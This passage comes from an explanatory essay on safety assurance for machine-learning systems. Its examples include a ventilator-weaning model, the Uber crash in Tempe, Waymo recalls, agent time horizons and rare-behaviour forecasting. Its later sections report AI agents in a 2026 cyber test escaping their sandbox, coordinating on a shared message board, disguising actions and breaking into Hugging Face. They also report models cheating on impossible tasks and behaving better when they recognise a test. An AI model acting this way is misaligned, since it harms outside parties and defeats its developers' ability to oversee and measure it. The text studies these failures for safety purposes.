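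Medical regulators also review many devices before sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a manufacturer to submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes to a model and how the manufacturer will test them. The FDA reviews the plan before the changed models exist, and if it authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

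### A safety case for a clinical model

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) examines what explanations can contribute to the approval of a medical model. Its example is a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a mechanical ventilator within the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to reinsert it urgently, while each extra day on the ventilator prolongs the patient's discomfort and the risk of pneumonia. The safety requirement is that the prediction be timely.

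The model is a convolutional neural network with 25 inputs, which the researchers trained on hospital records from a database called MIMIC-III. They arranged the argument for its safety as a tree of claims:

| Claim | Evidence offered | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | None in this study | The whole claim |
| The choice of algorithm weighs performance against explainability | Comparison of six algorithms | Nothing listed |
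| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influential training examples | Evidence on other training choices |
| The software is correctly built | None in this study | The whole claim |
| The model performs well | The same comparison | Nothing listed |
| The model relies on clinically sensible factors | Average attributions, medical literature and clinicians' opinions | Nothing listed |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Evidence for other patients |

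Explanations support three of the seven claims. The evidence for performance was the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of patients. The network scored 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree, the two readable alternatives. A claim about timeliness would also need the number of patients who would come off the ventilator too early at the decision threshold a hospital chose, which this measure doesn't show because it averages over all possible thresholds.

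**Influential training examples.** Some patients in the records had a failed extubation, meaning their breathing tube had to be put back within 48 hours. Jia and colleagues trained one model with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two models disagreed. The model trained without them correctly recommended continued ventilation. Three of the 15 training examples that most harmed the other model's prediction were patients with failed extubations, and more of the influential patients in this group harmed the prediction than helped it, so the researchers left the group out. This is a reasonable use of an explanation to choose between models, but it concerns one test patient, and the significance of three in 15 depends on how common such patients were in the training data.

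**Attributions.** To see which factors the model used, Jia and colleagues averaged attributions from a method called DeepLIFT over the whole dataset. The highest scores went to the patient's level of sedation, the proportion of oxygen in the inhaled air, the ventilator's mode and two measures of airway pressure. Clinicians and published weaning checklists support using these factors. Ethnicity, sex and age scored near zero, as the researchers had expected.

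Clinicians can judge this result even though they can't read the network. The near-zero scores are less reassuring, because a low average can hide an effect in a small group of patients. A more direct test would change the recorded ethnicity of every patient, run the model again, and count the recommendations that changed.

**Counterfactuals.** The robustness evidence concerns a 78-year-old woman for whom the model recommended continued ventilation with a score of 0.93. A search found three sets of changes that brought the score below the threshold of 0.5:

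| Counterfactual | Inputs changed | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.36 |

Jia and colleagues take the need to change at least five inputs as a sign that the model is robust for this patient. But the search shows only that five changes are enough. All three counterfactuals lower one of the pressure settings to 5, change the ventilator's mode and record that the patient passed a trial of breathing unaided. The researchers could run the model with only these three changes to see whether they are enough, and a verifier might be able to prove that no set of fewer than five changes is.

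A changed recommendation may also be correct. A patient who has just passed a breathing trial is a better candidate for coming off the ventilator, so a model that did not use the result would be worse. The counterfactual is evidence about tolerance only if someone specifies which changes should not affect the recommendation, such as ordinary measurement error in the heart rate.

Jia and colleagues say that one patient is too few to demonstrate robustness and that their argument as a whole would not justify using the model on patients. They conclude that explanations are valuable but insufficient to assure safety. Current methods describe what a model does, so a clinician still has to judge whether it should do that. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure the quality of an explanation. Jia and colleagues recommend adding formal verification, measures of test coverage and, often, clinical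 trials. Developers also have to regenerate the explanations whenever the model changes.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its report in November 2019.

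The car's logs recorded how the system had classified her and what it planned to do:

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Lost that classification and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle again, now in the car's path, and began a one-second delay |
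| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded an alarm and began to slow the car |

These logs make a very good post-hoc explanation. The sensors had detected her in plenty of time, but the system did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Whenever her classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently.

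By a rough calculation, the car was about 110 metres away when it first detected her, travelling at 44 miles per hour, or about 20 metres per second. At the braking rate in the earlier stopping-distance example, it needed only about 39 metres to stop. When the system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 23 metres remained, and the car covered most of that distance during the delay.

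The investigators could learn all this without interpreting a neural network, because Uber's system stored its classifications and predicted paths as separate quantities with clear meanings. A system that passed camera images through one large network and produced only steering and braking commands would have left them much less to read. They would have had to depend on attributions or on rerunning the network on altered versions of the recorded images. Nobody can add useful records after a crash, which is a good reason to require them as a condition of approval.

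Uber could have found the most important limit earlier. The system had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk and could not classify them as pedestrians. On a closed track, engineers could have moved a dummy across the road at various distances from a crosswalk and recorded when the car began to brake. This test would have revealed the problem even if they didn't know its cause. They also knew the length of the delay, because the design fixed it. At 44 miles per hour, the car travelled about 20 metres during the delay, so engineers could have calculated the speeds at which it could not stop in time after a late detection.

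But no test would have revealed this limit if the specification had contained the same omission. Someone first had to list "a person crossing away from a crosswalk" among the conditions, and leaving it out is the kind of hazard analysis failure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe. The NTSB named the inattention of the operator, who had been looking at her phone, as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. McDermid and colleagues argue that showing how a model reached its output doesn't justify that output, so a full explanation has to lead back to decisions that people made during development.

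### Recalls of driverless taxis

More recently, investigators have used individual crashes to draw conclusions about a whole set of conditions. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into the driverless taxi company Waymo after several of its cars hit obstacles that a competent driver would have avoided. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because their software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. It had installed corrected software across the fleet by the end of 2024.

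The recall describes part of the failure set, namely thin or suspended barriers in general, including those that no Waymo car has hit. Engineers could have looked for this weakness before deployment by varying a chain's thickness, height and lighting in a simulator. But they might not have thought to test chains, and in this case they got the idea from the crashes.

Waymo could more easily have foreseen the condition behind another recall. In December 2025, it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Traffic law specified what a driver must do in this situation before the cars were built. The school district in Austin, Texas, also reported at least five further violations after Waymo had updated its software. Explaining why the earlier cars failed to stop can guide a repair, but showing that the repair works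 requires testing the updated software over a range of buses, roads and traffic.

### What regulators should require

Some philosophers argue that regulators should require evidence of reliability but not explanations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that medicine has long used treatments whose mechanism nobody understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers discovered how it works. Theories about mechanisms have also led doctors to recommend treatments that later failed in trials. London therefore thinks that regulators should ask for careful validation of a model's accuracy in a well-defined use, and that demanding explanations could deprive patients of a more accurate model.

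Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma reach a similar conclusion in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They rely on Durán's computational reliabilism, which bases trust on outside evidence such as verification and validation, robustness analysis, expert knowledge and a record of earlier successes and failures. They add that even a reliable result doesn't determine what a doctor should do, because treatment also depends on the patient's values and circumstances.

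This position is strongest where people can observe many outcomes and the acceptable failure rate is not extremely low. If a group of hospitals checked 3,000 weaning recommendations and found none dangerous, the zero-failure rule would support a claim of at most 1 dangerous recommendation in 1,000. No trial can provide the same support for a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, so a regulator has to accept some evidence from how the system is built, whether from a proof, an understanding of the mechanism or the protection other components provide.

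The comparison with drugs is also limited because aspirin's chemistry is the same in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on local equipment and record-keeping. A model's accuracy in a trial at one hospital therefore may not hold at another. London's requirement of a well-defined use addresses this only if the definition includes these local conditions and someone checks them.

In her 2019 article, which also objects to unfaithful explanations, Rudin suggests a rule against deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. She argues that an equally good interpretable model often exists, especially for tables of meaningful quantities like a patient's age and blood pressure.

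Jia and colleagues accept the same preference but chose the neural network because it performed much better in their comparison. It's unclear how fair that comparison was. Their random forest scored 0.748, worse than the single decision tree's 0.808, although a random forest combines many trees and usually does better than one. More careful tuning or newer interpretable methods might narrow the gap. Rudin's rule would at least require a developer to look for a competitive readable model.

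A readable model lets a regulator check its logic for obvious mistakes, such as a rule that treats a missing measurement as a healthy one. She would still need to know its failure envelope, which may not be clear from the formula, as with braking model B.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants both kinds of evidence. In *Navigating the Runway*, it calls for AI systems to meet the same certification standards as any other system in civil aviation, and considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their decisions. It also wants their workings to be accessible after a failure. If that requirement were applied strictly to a network's internal computation, it would exclude most large neural networks, because current methods recover only part of that computation. A requirement to record inputs, outputs and meaningful intermediate results is more achievable,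 and such records were enough to explain the Tempe crash.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if engineers can provide only weak assurance for one component, the system generally needs another component to compensate. This could be a *guard*, a simpler program that checks the system while it runs and that engineers can assure to a high standard. The guard keeps the system inside a *viability domain*, a region of operation where it remains safe. A nuclear plant's protection system, for example, can enforce limits on pressure, temperature and flow without a detailed picture of the reactor core.

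This can reduce the amount of testing considerably. Suppose the target is at most one accident in 10 million hours. Testing the complete system directly would take about 30 million hours without an accident. Suppose instead that a model makes a dangerous error at most once in 1,000 hours, and a guard fails to catch at most 1 in 10,000 of those errors. Then

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

By the zero-failure rule, about 3,000 failure-free hours would support the claim about the model, and engineers could test the guard by introducing 30,000 errors. Each claim has 95 per cent confidence, so the two together have at least 90 per cent. The calculation doesn't require an explanation of the model's errors, but the introduced errors must resemble the real ones. If the model mostly fails in fog and the guard uses a camera that fog also blinds, tests on clear days would greatly overestimate how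 well the guard works. An explanation of the model's past errors can help engineers choose realistic ones to introduce.

A guard also needs a rule that is simpler than the model's task. For the ventilator, it could block a recommendation to remove the tube unless the patient has passed a breathing trial. For a car, it could be an emergency brake with its own sensors. The Volvo that Uber used in Tempe came with such a system, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Volvo later simulated variations of the crash with the system switched on, and the car avoided the pedestrian in most of them.

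Guards are much harder to design for a model sold for many uses. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the developer of such a model doesn't know the environment it will work in, so whoever builds each application has to describe that environment, identify its hazards and write the safety requirements.

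## Language models and agents

The developer of a general-purpose language model has to set limits for uses that nobody can list in advance. This is even harder for an *agent*, a language model that can run programs and use other tools, because an agent changes its surroundings as it works.

Defining a failure set requires a range of possible inputs and a specification. Braking model A takes one number as input and has one acceptable output. An agent's input is any text that reaches it, including web pages, error messages and notes from other agents, and nobody can write down every acceptable way of carrying out a request. If a file is missing, for example, an agent is allowed to look for it on a public website but not to log in with a stranger's password. In its technical report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish cheating from a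 welcome shortcut when training a model.

Even if an agent rarely exceeds its limits on any single action, it may be likely to do so at some point in a long task. If it stays within its limits on 99.99 per cent of its actions, and the actions are independent, it has a 90 per cent chance of staying within them throughout a task of 1,000 actions but only a 37 per cent chance over 10,000. Real actions are seldom independent, because an agent that has found a way around one obstacle can use it again. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, so test results may not represent its behaviour in use.

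### Time horizons at different success rates

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a measurement that resembles a failure envelope, the length of task that an agent can complete at a given success rate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, runs agents on more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

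For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the company Anthropic, the horizon was at least 16 hours at 50 per cent success but only about 3 hours at 80 per cent. A user who needs higher reliability therefore has to accept a much lower limit. METR's curve is logistic, so with h for the 50 per cent horizon and t for the length of the task,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

If h is exactly 16 hours, the 80 per cent figure implies that k is about 0.83. We can then extend the curve to higher success rates:

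| Required success rate | Longest task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | at least 16 hours | METR's estimate |
| 80% | about 3 hours | METR's estimate |
| 90% | about 70 minutes | extrapolation |
| 99% | about 4 minutes | extrapolation |
| 99.9% | about 14 seconds | extrapolation |

The last three rows only illustrate the shape of the curve. If the true 50 per cent horizon is longer than 16 hours and the 80 per cent figure is right, the curve is flatter and those three limits are shorter. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. For example, if 2 tasks in 100 are impossible, even a perfect agent scores only 98 per cent.

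METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon is the time a human expert would need, not how long the agent runs. The experts were new to each task, so a person who already knew the project would probably be faster. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and can be scored automatically, and agents did worse on messier tasks.

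A task's length is also a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed at it. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who needs high reliability could use this agent for the tasks at which it always succeeds, but the horizon doesn't identify them, so they would have to test the agent repeatedly on their own kind of task.

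A time horizon measures what an agent can achieve, but not whether it stays within its authority. METR looks for runs in which an agent cheated and rescores them, but the published horizon doesn't show how often agents cheated.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release it to people who send billions. By the zero-failure rule, 1,000 queries without a harmful output support a failure rate of at most 0.3 per cent, or up to 3,000 harmful outputs per million queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from the same queries by measuring how close each one came to producing a harmful output.

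Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that the model refuses today may get a harmful answer on another attempt. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query produces the behaviour its *elicitation probability*, p. Their forecast works as follows:

1. Measure p for each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
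4. To forecast the highest score among n queries, find the score that a share 1/n of queries exceed, which is ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert the score back to a probability, exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of S(ψ) becomes approximately linear at high scores.

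Suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. The number of zeros has fallen from 6 to 4, a drop of a third. Under the formula, it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries:

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
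| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 (forecast) |

In this case, a test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly find no harmful outputs, but a set of a million queries is forecast to probably include one that produces a harmful output about once in 15 attempts. Queries that rarely produce harmful outputs can also be dangerous in large numbers. If 500,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one is over 99 per cent.

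Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers measured the probability that each query would produce one particular harmful sentence, a measurement that takes a single pass through the model. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 queries and compared it with the results from separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, whereas the method fits a line to the ten highest.

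| Quantity forecast | Average error, line through top ten | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 means the forecast was typically off by a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72 per cent of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline, so it more often erred on the side of caution.

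Checking for one harmful sentence can miss the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Their predictions of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.17 in powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. This method requires at least 100 answers per query, so it takes much more computation.

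Jones and colleagues also applied the method to misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that assigned a model different jobs and personalities, then gave it multiple-choice questions. When no set of instructions in the test sample had made the model favour the misaligned answer, the forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

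This method needs only a model's outputs and their probabilities, unlike methods that estimate rare outputs from the model's internals. It assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as later ones, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt their queries to the model. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, far less than is needed to go from a test to billions of queries. Someone also has to name the behaviour beforehand and be able to recognise it in an output. That is feasible for dangerous instructions but much harder for an agent that might misuse its tools in a way nobody has thought of.

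### What verifiers can prove about transformers

A verifier would avoid extrapolation, but verification is still mostly infeasible for language models. Researchers often use *zonotopes* to carry sets of values through a transformer. A zonotope is the set of all points c + Gβ, where c is the centre, G is a matrix, and each entry of β ranges from −1 to 1. Two quantities that depend on the same uncertain input share an entry of β. If one is 3 + 0.1β and the other is 2 + 0.1β, their difference is exactly 1, whereas interval bounds would only place it between 0.8 and 1.2.

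*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA, one of the closed-loop tools discussed earlier, to verify language models with zonotopes. CORA computes exactly how a linear layer transforms a zonotope. For a nonlinear layer, it uses a linear approximation and adds an interval large enough to contain the error.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The method tries to certify that small changes to the input won't change the model's top choice for the next token. Calculating in detail how every token's score responds would take too much computation, so the method tracks a shortlist closely and uses a cruder bound for the rest. For changes of up to 0.002, it certified 20 of 50 samples.

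These certificates are weaker than a sound verifier's proofs. Some were wrong until the researchers raised a safety factor in the bounds from 1.5 to 2, which lowered the certified share from 54 to 40 per cent. They found no wrong certificates after that, but they used only 50 samples for GPT-2. By the zero-failure rule, even 50 correct certificates would be consistent with an error rate as high as 6 per cent.

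The certified changes also don't reflect how text varies. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and replacing one word with another generally changes those numbers by far more than 0.002. Each certificate covers only the next token after one passage of text. An agent may produce millions of tokens, and no verifier can yet prove that all the resulting actions will stay within the agent's authority.

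### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents ran in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and one another. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that had escaped the sandbox broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

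Two staff from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to reconstruct what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used a shared software service as a message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

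METR's explanation starts with impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags. But they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained flags, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

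Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Their stated reasons for joining were that it would help the group's research into cheating and that they should help their peers. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack joined it.

This post-hoc explanation is unusually detailed, but METR openly describes its weaknesses. The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it, and those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. Written reasoning may also not accurately reflect the computation behind it. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised, although the cases METR found were small experiments.

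The investigators also couldn't run the main model, an internal research model that OpenAI had withdrawn after the incident, so they couldn't test whether its agents would have behaved differently with solvable tasks or without a message board. Their investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations to cover these causes and whether agents would do something worse in other circumstances. Investigators can't answer that last question by reading the transcripts of one incident, so it calls for a characterisation.

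### What OpenAI knew beforehand

The behaviour had first appeared two months earlier. On 8 May, during training, an agent that couldn't open the files it needed tried to get around the network restrictions. Within days, other agents were leaving each other requests for missing files. By late May, an internal team had observed both the messages and unauthorised internet access.

On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made the service unavailable, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents set up a new message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face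 breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI therefore had evidence that its agents could behave this way, but it had not measured when or how often they would. It analysed two of the conditions afterwards.

One condition was whether the task could be solved. There were 198 tasks out of 898 (22 per cent) that no model had solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The other condition was how long an agent could work. Agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to probe the sandbox and join the message board.

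Before the incident, OpenAI could have varied both the allowance and whether the tasks were solvable. The allowance is a setting, and repeated attempts at each task would have shown which ones no model could solve. OpenAI could then have tested every combination, with agents working alone and in groups, to estimate how often they broke out of bounds. Engineers would have needed a secure place to run these tests, but they wouldn't have needed to know why the agents behaved as they did.

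A small test could have missed the collective behaviour. Suppose that 1 agent in 1,000 would start a message board. A test of 100 agents would have a 90 per cent chance of including no such agent, while a run of 20,000 would include about 20. Once one agent has started a board, many others can find it, so their failures are no longer independent and the zero-failure rule doesn't apply. METR concludes that the group achieved things that even a long-running agent probably could not have achieved alone. The operating conditions should therefore include the number of agents that can reach one another.

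The model also changed during training. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the main research model and found that agents tried to probe their surroundings more often as training went on, and that the most serious forms of unauthorised communication increased sharply. A measurement from May might therefore have been too low by July.

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its own evidence supports "unexpected" better than "rare". More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving messages for each other since May.

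Since the incident, OpenAI has built a test that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This helps characterise the model because it compares its behaviour under two sets of conditions. OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That result is weaker evidence about future incidents because OpenAI developed the expanded monitoring knowing about this one.

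OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar sequence with a model for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Explanations of the failures helped staff choose the tests, but only after people had seen the model fail.

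### Limits found before release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the release after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI could make this decision without knowing why the model exceeded its scope, because failing this requirement was sufficient reason not to release it.

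Passing the same tests would have been weaker evidence, partly because models can recognise tests. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information from the user. In their tests, the training lowered the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they were being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore occur only in tests.

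A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model exceeds its authority in 5 per cent of the tasks it treats as real and in 0.1 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, the measured rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

If a later version recognises 99 per cent of tests, the measured rate drops to about 0.15 per cent. The rate in real use is 5 per cent for both versions if neither mistakes real tasks for tests.

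Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote at length about how a scorer would judge them, and their mistaken ideas about it contributed to the attack. The failure rate in a test can therefore be higher or lower than the rate in real use. Developers can reduce the difference by making tests more realistic or by measuring behaviour in real use under close monitoring, although the second approach exposes people to the failures that developers are trying to count.

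### Safety cases before training continues

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold while the company ran smaller experiments to gather more evidence of alignment. In September, OpenAI proposed that developers have a safety case before continuing such training runs.

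A safety case normally supports a decision to deploy a system, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also describes it this way. For frontier models, the argument has to begin earlier. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and it caused harm during a test. The operating conditions in the safety case therefore have to include the training and testing environments, including which tools the agents can use, how long they can run and how many can communicate with each other.

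Each stage of training produces a different model, so developers would also have to repeat the measurements at intervals and set a threshold at which they would stop training. OpenAI now plans to set such thresholds for misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning.

Nobody can yet reliably bound how often a frontier agent will try to exceed its authority, so the argument will probably have to rest largely on containment. In its new design, OpenAI assumes that an agent may take control of any single component, and puts several independent barriers between the agents and the internet. Engineers can specify what a network barrier has to block far more precisely than they can specify good behaviour, but they still have to show that the barriers don't share a weakness. Before the incident, many sandboxes could reach one software service that also had a route to the outside, so agents that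 took control of it could get past both the separation between sandboxes and the block on internet access.
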